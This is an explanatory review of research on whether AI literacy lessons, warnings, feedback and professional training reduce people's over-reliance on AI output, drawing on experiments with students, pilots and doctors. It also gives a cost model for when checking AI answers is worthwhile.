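The game raised self-rated AI literacy by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the video. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because the video also covered AI's limitations. The study had no group without a lesson, so the fall could also come from asking people the same question twice.

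People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half of the comparison group had done so, that would mean a drop from 50% to about 37%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower. Neither self-rated literacy nor trust accounted for the effect in the statistical model. The game's examples of persuasion may have mattered more than its general account of how models learn, but the experiment did not test them separately.

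This shows that a short lesson can change behaviour, but the change looks like general resistance, because the chatbot became less successful in all three situations, including when it asked for money for children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point to signs that people still distinguished between good and bad requests. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave the charity more than the comparison group did (about $72 against $63) and gave the chatbot that named no cause less ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are weak evidence that the game improved people's judgement.

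### Why some warnings have worked

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The second result matters more for calibration, because scepticism alone could not have reduced under-reliance.

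A recent experiment also found a benefit. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 Spanish-speaking students to imagine they were doctors and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave a recommendation for each sample. It was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the cells were split 40 to 60, and right about all the others. Before starting, some students learned that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some learned that 80% were correct, and some learned nothing about accuracy.

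Students who heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones, compared with 29% among students who heard nothing. They rejected fewer than 2% of the correct ones, about the same as the other groups. The benefit was statistically clear only in the second half of the trials with AI advice. Students who heard that 80% of the recommendations were correct followed 20% of the wrong ones, a rate not clearly different from that of either other group. It is therefore unclear whether stating the error rate works better than stating the equivalent success rate.

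These students could do the task well without help, because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. The uninformed students' choices correspond to a d′ of about 2.9, compared with 0.73 for the Estonian students who read the shorter text. With a d′ that high, a warning that changed only their c, from −0.9 to −0.5, would have led them to follow about 18% of the wrong recommendations instead of 29%, while rejecting fewer than 3% of the right ones. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from scepticism alone. On a hard puzzle, where right and wrong answers look much alike, the same shift also makes people reject many right answers.

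This difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict between the experiments. A warning can prompt people to use an ability only if they already have it. Even on the easy task, the warning helped only partly. In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who had an AI and a warning still made more errors than students who worked without an AI.

The kind of AI may also matter. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated systems, which people may trust differently from language models. Someone using an unfamiliar system has only the researcher's description to rely on, so they can learn a lot from a warning. Most ChatGPT users already know that it makes mistakes, and many people who read Zhou and colleagues' cards said they already knew this.

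Warnings also differ in how much they tell people about where to expect errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments in which people used AI that sometimes gave false information, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. More specific information looked more promising. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and others, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. Chiang and Yin's warning was similarly specific, telling people when to be suspicious.

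A specific warning can improve discrimination by giving people a reason to treat some outputs differently from others. The text given to the Estonian students mentioned mathematics and logic as weak points, but all eight puzzles involved mathematics or logic, so the warning could not help students decide which answers to doubt. To be useful, a warning has to apply to some of the outputs a person will see and not to others. Whoever writes it also has to know where the system fails, which is difficult with language models because their errors can be hard to predict.

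## Do longer courses with practice do better?

Courses that last for hours or weeks can give students time to practice judging AI output, which a four-minute text can't do. They also reliably improve the knowledge and skills they teach. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis of 57 results from 16 articles on school AI classes, found an average gain in AI literacy of 0.89 standard deviations, enough to lift the average pupil to about the 81st percentile of pupils who haven't had the lessons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.24, so the true effect is probably substantial even if it is below 0.89. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* (2024), which combined 64 studies, found almost the same effect (0.90), with larger gains in knowledge and thinking than in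 attitudes.

These figures show how well pupils learned the class content, but not whether they relied on real AI output more wisely afterwards. For example, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Use AI for Learning*) tested a module with plenty of practice in 11 secondary-school classrooms, but they measured pupils' prompting skill and confidence.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) proposes that schools make calibrated trust an explicit aim. It cites a review of 89 classroom activities on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. In 69 of them, pupils only used a model, without changing how it worked. Haritz and colleagues want pupils to act out, alter and build simple models so that they can trace an error to its cause. They base their case partly on experiments in which people were more willing to use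 an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. But greater willingness is a change in response bias, and doesn't show that people got better at spotting errors. Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their approach.

### A two-hour workshop in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) did measure behaviour. It compared 76 pupils at a French school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Most were 13 to 15 years old.

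The workshop began with how language models produce text and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete. The class then discussed common faults in AI answers. After that, small groups practised on a series of prompts. They predicted whether each one would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. None of this practice used the science problems that came later.

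Two days after the workshop, each pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, while the other three left out something important and were likely to produce a vague or incomplete answer. Nobody told the pupils that the prompts differed in this way. For each problem, they decided whether to use the suggested prompt, rated whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

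| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils accepted fewer poor prompts and about as many good ones. This is more encouraging than Puppart and Aru's finding that a text about ChatGPT's limits mainly led students to reject more right answers. But the difference in d′, which measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, could be due to chance (p = .150), so some of the improvement may have been general caution. Also, a pupil who can spot a vague prompt may still believe a false answer to a precise one.

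The ratings of the chatbot's answers come closer to calibrated trust. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct after a good prompt than after a poor one, and this tendency was stronger among workshop pupils (p = .012). The researchers didn't collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they couldn't check each answer. They assumed that good prompts had produced good answers and poor prompts poor ones, a pattern they had confirmed in separate tests. The comparison also covers only the prompts that pupils accepted, and these differed somewhat between the two groups.

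The largest difference was in follow-up questions. A pupil can ask one after noticing that an answer doesn't solve the problem, without knowing what is wrong with it. Clerc and colleagues found that workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt also scored about 5 points out of 20 higher on their final answers. They found no such benefit in the other group. Being suspicious of a prompt apparently helps only pupils who know how to write a better one, since pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while workshop pupils scored no lower.

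The workshop had a modest effect on final scores. A randomly chosen workshop pupil would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62% of the time. Both groups averaged little more than half marks, even with a chatbot to help them.

Pupils' questionnaire ratings did not robustly predict how they dealt with prompts and answers. Their ratings of AI, including how far they trusted it, had a correlation of 0.01 with their final scores, and their ratings of their own metacognition had a correlation of 0.04. The workshop also barely changed what pupils said about AI, although it seems to have changed what they did with it. The AI questionnaire was adapted and had not been validated for this age group, which may partly explain the mismatch.

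### How much the French results can prove

Which classes attended the workshop depended on their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. The groups gave similar answers to the AI questionnaire beforehand, but nobody measured how good they were at science. The main analyses also accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for pupils sharing a class. Classmates have the same teachers and influence each other, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

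Another problem is that Clerc and colleagues had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Workshop pupils had to turn up twice to be counted and comparison pupils only once, so the workshop group may have ended up with more conscientious pupils. They also excluded 19 pupils who didn't finish all six problems.

Two days is also a short delay. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes teaching AI literacy by exposing students to AI failures, cites misinformation research in which the protection from advance warnings weakened after about 13 days without a reminder. If AI lessons fade at a similar rate, the French test came too early to detect the decline.

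### What feedback adds to facts

Students can learn that AI makes mistakes by reading about it. Practice with feedback, in which they judge an answer and then learn whether they were right, can also show them how often a particular system makes mistakes and what those mistakes look like.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters. American undergraduates discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the model was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of.

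Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave up their correct answer after talking with the model with a good record, compared with 21% for the model with a bad record. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% for the model with the good record and 48% for the one with the bad record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, instructions to think critically and a warning that the model might be wrong did not enable students to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one.

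The 67% also shows that students learned from this kind of feedback how often the model was right, and so how readily to accept its answers (response bias, or c, in signal detection terms), but not how to recognise a wrong answer (discrimination, or d′). An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues supports this reading. Students were asked a question they knew little about, and the model's last argument was right for about half of them and wrong for the rest. The model persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

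People can quickly get better at telling when an AI is right if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. People had to say whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. People learned the result after each of 50 judgements, and the experiment took about nine minutes.

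When the AI's higher confidence meant higher accuracy, people accepted 72% of its right judgements and 48% of its wrong ones in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 90% and 18%. d′ rose from about 0.6 to about 2.2, while c barely changed. Another group, whose AI overstated its confidence, learned to allow for this and did about as well by the end.

Someone who used the clue in this experiment perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Language models seldom give such a clear clue. Feedback can teach people to use signs of error, such as a reference that no library lists, but only where such signs exist.

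People also seem to apply what they learn about AI errors mostly to the topics they were taught. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people learned about a language model's typical failures and then predicted which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions improved in ten academic subjects, nine of which the lesson had specifically mentioned, and got worse in four others.

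Teachers need a supply of convincing errors for this kind of practice. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that makes them on purpose. Pupils set up their own chatbot, and a separate AI model rates their instructions. If the instructions are vague or inconsistent, the tool rewrites the chatbot's reply, without telling the pupil, so that it reads well but is wrong. Teachers who use such a tool don't have to depend on the mistakes current models happen to make. But the tool stops adding errors once the instructions are good enough, so pupils may wrongly conclude that a well-instructed chatbot can be trusted.

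### Courses that last a semester

Longer courses give students more practice, but researchers have mostly evaluated them using students' self-reports. *Demystify, Use, Reflect* (2025) describes a university computing course with 272 students. By the end, more of them said they checked facts or compared sources when using a language model. This is weak evidence of their actual behavior, because students who have just spent a semester hearing about fact-checking know which answer is expected.

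*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in a university course on data visualisation. Students used a small language model that runs on a laptop, which the researchers chose partly because it makes mistakes often enough for students to notice. One group had to work out an approach before consulting the model, another had to check its output against course materials, and a third could use it freely.

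At the end of the course, students who had to think first rated the AI least credible, with an average of 5.65 after adjusting for initial ratings. The average was 6.22 for those who had to check its output and 6.60 for those who used it freely. Only the difference between the highest and lowest averages was statistically clear, and just 42 students completed all three surveys. Islam and colleagues describe the result as recalibration, but they did not measure whether students accepted fewer wrong outputs or rejected more right ones.

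OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a much larger trial, with over 1,000 students and a different aim. Researchers at Bocconi University, working with OpenAI, tested whether access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved students' work. Both did, in different ways. But better work doesn't show that students can tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, because a good tool can improve the work of someone who accepts everything it produces.

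According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, to test a course properly, researchers would need to randomly assign students to the course, facts-only lessons or no lessons, measure their calibration directly, and observe how they use AI some time later. No published trial of a semester-long course appears to meet all these conditions.

### Lessons that go out of date

*Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of the organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool to draw a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wanted children not to "over trust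 these tools".

The map is a memorable example of AI failing badly at something that looks easy. But a tool that garbles the labels on a picture may still answer written questions about Egypt correctly, so pupils who become warier of all AI output will have learned the wrong thing. The map's errors are also obvious to anyone who has seen a map of the world, so the demonstration gives no practice with errors that people miss. The district's course for students comes closer to that, because it shows a chatbot inventing studies for a research paper. Ray Knauer, a teacher who attended the training, worried about both scaring students away from AI and encouraging them to run to it.

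Any such demonstration also goes out of date quickly. Phan and colleagues (January 2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The tools make the comparison inexact, but they can't account for most of the rise. A pupil who learned in early 2025 that AI can't answer expert questions, and who still believes it, is now badly misinformed.

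Suppose a pupil learns to be as cautious as user B in the earlier example (d′ = 1.0, c = 0). If she stays that cautious with a later AI that is right 95% of the time, she makes good decisions in 69% of cases, while a classmate who accepts every answer makes good decisions in 95%. She does less harm overall than he does only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

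Experience could correct her, but perhaps slowly. Li and Steyvers also tested an AI that was more often wrong when it was more confident. Even with feedback on every answer, 44% of the people in that group failed to learn the pattern, apparently because they couldn't give up their initial expectations. Deliberately weak models carry a related risk. One student in the experiment by Islam and colleagues saw how much a small model hallucinated and concluded that bigger models must hallucinate even more, although larger models are generally more accurate.

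Better models also make different mistakes. *VArsity* (2025), a study of language models in a power engineering course, reports that the models improved rapidly between late 2023 and early 2025. The logical errors that remained often resembled the students' own, so students are unlikely to notice them. *VArsity* advises teachers to keep up with what models can do and how they typically fail.

Methods for checking an answer probably stay useful longer than lists of things AI does badly. Looking up a reference in a library catalogue works just as well whether a model invents one reference in five or one in five hundred. A class could also test its current tool every term on questions whose answers the teacher knows, although a short test may well turn up no errors if the tool is reliable.

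## Does training protect professionals from automation bias?

Pilots, plant operators and doctors know their subject far better than most chatbot users, and they can often check an automated aid against other instruments or records. If training can protect anyone from automation bias, it should protect these professionals. Researchers began testing this with pilots in the 1990s.

### Errors in the cockpit

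The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. They make commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a professional who reports checking an automated aid may not have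 done so.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes experiments with students that show more precisely what instructions can change. In one, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave directions for responding. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong directions for six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

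Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid).

These students responded correctly to about 94% of the events where the aid was right and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −1.0, much like user A in the earlier example, although the students could have caught every wrong instruction by glancing at the gauges. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

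In the next experiment, 144 students did a similar task, alone or in pairs, after one of three kinds of instruction.

| What students heard before starting | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people who use such aids tend to make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid by checking | 2.59 |

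Explaining omission and commission errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the standard instructions. The order to check had no clear effect by itself, and neither did adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" beside every message. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version, also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

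A likely reason is that even a wrong instruction prompts people to look at the gauges. A missed event comes with no prompt, so people can catch it only by watching the gauges all the time, which is hard to do while steering.

In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is correct if "prevented" means eliminated, since even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a one-third reduction in commission errors is useful, and the quotation could easily lead readers to think training is useless.

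### Meeting failures in training

Manzey had also worked on experiments in which training changed behaviour considerably. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared telling people that an aid can fail with letting them see it fail. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

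All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly during training. For the others, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure these students knew which ones they had missed. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth, which was the last.

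When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. By the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure on the job as the second had from its special training. With only about eleven students in each group, these percentages depend on a few people, but the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

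The training did not noticeably help students catch the misdiagnosis. Across both groups, 74% ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more than the others did. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. People then checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

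Experiencing a failure therefore helped people more than a warning did, but only with the kind of failure they had experienced. Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees need to experience failures in each of an aid's main functions. Language models have many functions, so a doctor who has seen one invent a reference may still accept its misreading of a blood test.

On earlier faults, the students who went on to catch the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But checking was not always enough, since about a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

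### Forty-four trained doctors

The participants in these training experiments were students using aids that were simple by today's standards. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested qualified doctors aided by a language model. They ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and later published it in *NEJM AI*.

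The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, several times longer than most lessons researchers have tested. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional medical resources and, if they chose, ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

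A random half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps.

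| | Unchanged advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Best diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from about 8 to 20 points. The averages understate the effect of erroneous advice, because the second group received sound advice in half of its cases. If those doctors did as well as the others when the advice was sound, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where it contained errors.

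Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors safe from wrong advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, in which case the training prevented half the harm. They might also have lost 14, or fewer if the course made doctors overconfident about spotting errors.

The 2025 trial's registration requires all doctors to finish the training first, and the stated aim is to measure how much flawed advice affects them, not what the training adds. Related trials also lack an untrained group for comparison. All 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had training in AI, as did all 72 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up by Qazi's team. The 2025 trial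 therefore does not show that AI literacy training fails or that more of it should be required.

### Automation bias or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in response to the trial that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. On this view, a mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's confident guess might have misled the doctors just as much, and the result is little evidence about AI in particular.

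The trial cannot show whether wrong advice from a person would have produced the same gap in scores, because all the wrong advice came from ChatGPT. The registration treats the gap as a measure of automation bias, which assumes that the automation caused it. Some evidence from another field suggests that the source may matter little. Spearing and colleagues found that a misleading article on economics was about as persuasive whether readers thought ChatGPT or a human had written it.

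The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI, so some of the 14 points may not come from following bad advice. Suppose doctors score 75% on their own and 85% with good advice. Doctors who received bad advice in half their cases and ignored it would then average 80%. They would score 5 points lower than doctors who received only good advice, without making any commission errors.

If Zwaan and colleagues are right, patients are no safer, but practice in testing any suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and results would be a better remedy than lessons about how language models produce text.

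One experiment could settle both disputes. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to take the AI course before or after the test. Each doctor would diagnose some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The advice would be worded the same throughout, but some doctors would believe it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced colleague.

If wrong advice did equal harm under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it did more harm under the AI label, doctors would be biased towards automation in particular. The course would have protected doctors if those who had taken it followed wrong advice less often, and it would have improved their discrimination (d′) if they also kept following correct advice.

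Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one in Pakistan. By a rough calculation from the preprint's confidence interval, a trial with four groups (with or without training, and with or without errors in the advice) would need about 240 doctors in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved a 14-point loss. Comparing an AI with a colleague would require more doctors.

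### When the patients contradict the AI

Doctors also learn on the job by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* whether this would correct doctors' trust in a faulty AI. They used an online platform to recruit 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. None received AI training as part of the study.

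The doctors saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors saw each patient's label before deciding, and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

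| | First experiment: highly sensitive | First experiment: less sensitive | Second experiment: highly sensitive | Second experiment: less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors followed the labels when treating patients and still believed them at the end. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked. Only the first experiment asked doctors afterwards how reliable the AI's classification had been. They rated it 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Their ratings did not predict how closely they had followed the labels, which is another reason not to use trust scores as a measure of reliance.

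Following the labels also made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, doctors treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the "highly sensitive" label and saw about 19 recover. They treated about 17 of the others and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but anyone who remembered only the recoveries would think the drug worked better in the first. In the second experiment, the evidence that the drug was useless was easiest to find among the "less sensitive" patients. Doctors treated about 11 of them and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered.

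Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But these reasons better explain why the doctors initially believed the labels than why they ignored 60 outcomes when rating the drug.

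Unlike the doctors, people in the experiment by Li and Steyvers quickly learned when to accept an AI's answer, but they heard each time whether the AI had been right. The doctors learned only whether each patient had recovered. No single recovery could prove a label wrong, so they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients. In medical practice, too, doctors mostly learn only how their patients fared, and usually much later, so they can't count on experience to reveal a faulty tool.

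### Clinical experience and the order of advice

Experience in the field offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
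|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have lowered their accuracy by giving them good reason to trust the system.

A larger study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, was more reassuring. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department (Columbia DBMI), these explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.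 Medical students, despite their training, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while novices treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

Knowledge of skin disease and practice in diagnosing it apparently protected the doctors here, and no course in AI literacy provides either. This may also help explain why the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues did so badly, since the disease was invented and they had no clinical experience of it.

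However, the doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with an explanation. Xu had expected this to happen less in doctors than in laypeople. Vinas and colleagues also showed doctors the AI's label before each decision, which they note is the most common arrangement in practice.

A hospital could ask doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they open the AI's. This is a habit rather than knowledge about AI, and it takes minutes to teach. But Berger and colleagues found that people tend to keep a wrong first answer even when the AI's is right. Deciding first may therefore protect doctors from the AI's mistakes partly by making them less willing to accept its corrections. Whether patients benefit depends on how often the doctor is wrong and the AI is right.

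## Why do people who know that AI errs still accept its errors?

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, but ChatGPT's errors still misled them. Most people who use chatbots also know that chatbots make mistakes. They accept wrong answers anyway, partly because they can't tell which answers are wrong just from knowing that some are, and partly because checking often isn't worth the effort. Many also overestimate how well they are doing, and people who would otherwise admit that they don't know something tend not to when an AI offers an answer.

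### An average doesn't identify the wrong answer

Suppose a user knows that an AI gets one answer in ten wrong but can't tell which ones are wrong. Each answer is then 90% likely to be right, so if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, she does best to accept them all. After a hundred answers, she can be almost certain that she has accepted some errors, although she never had a reason to reject any particular answer.

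People can seldom spot an error from the wording of an answer, because language models produce errors as fluently as facts. UC Irvine (2025), describing experiments by Steyvers and others, reports that the models' default answers did not indicate how confident the models were.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, observed which answers people chose to check. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could question the chatbot further or search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The study found no detectable difference between right and wrong answers in whether people opened an ordinary website.

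People did have impressions of which questions were hard for the chatbot, but these mostly changed how readily they accepted its answers. When perceived difficulty was one standard deviation higher, the odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about 85% lower if it was wrong and 79% lower if it was right. (People rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.)

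People can recognise a particular wrong answer only if they know the subject or have some way to check. Knowledge of skin disease probably protected the primary care doctors in Xu's study. Feeling familiar with a subject is not enough. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic accepted more of the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, one standard deviation more familiarity went with 36% lower odds of choosing the correct answer. Some of these people may have been like the strongest opponents of GM food, who rated their understanding highest and scored lowest.

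*VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts could over-trust wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The experts specialized in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves more familiar with seven AI-related items found the correct answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do clearly worse when it was right. However, they were not clearly less likely to agree with its wrong answers. Their advantage may therefore have come mainly from finding the right answer after they rejected the chatbot's.

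### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. A simple sum shows when checking pays:

q × s × L > C

- q is the chance that the answer is wrong
- s is the chance that a check finds the error
- L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer
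- C is the cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of all errors, and an undetected error takes 60 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time on average only if q, the chance that an answer is wrong, is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 60), or about 7%. The table shows the expected time lost over 100 answers, assuming that checks never lead the user to reject a correct answer.

| AI's error rate | Minutes lost without checking | Minutes lost when checking everything |
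|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 260 |
| 5% | 300 | 350 |
| 10% | 600 | 500 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 800 |

The threshold depends heavily on the other quantities. If an error would waste 100 hours instead of one, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.07%, or one answer in 1,500. If an error would waste one hour but the user knows so little that a check finds only one error in 20, checking is worthwhile only above 67%. For a historian who needs ten seconds to look over a date and catches 80% of the wrong ones, it is worthwhile above about 0.35%. Subject knowledge makes checks faster and more effective.

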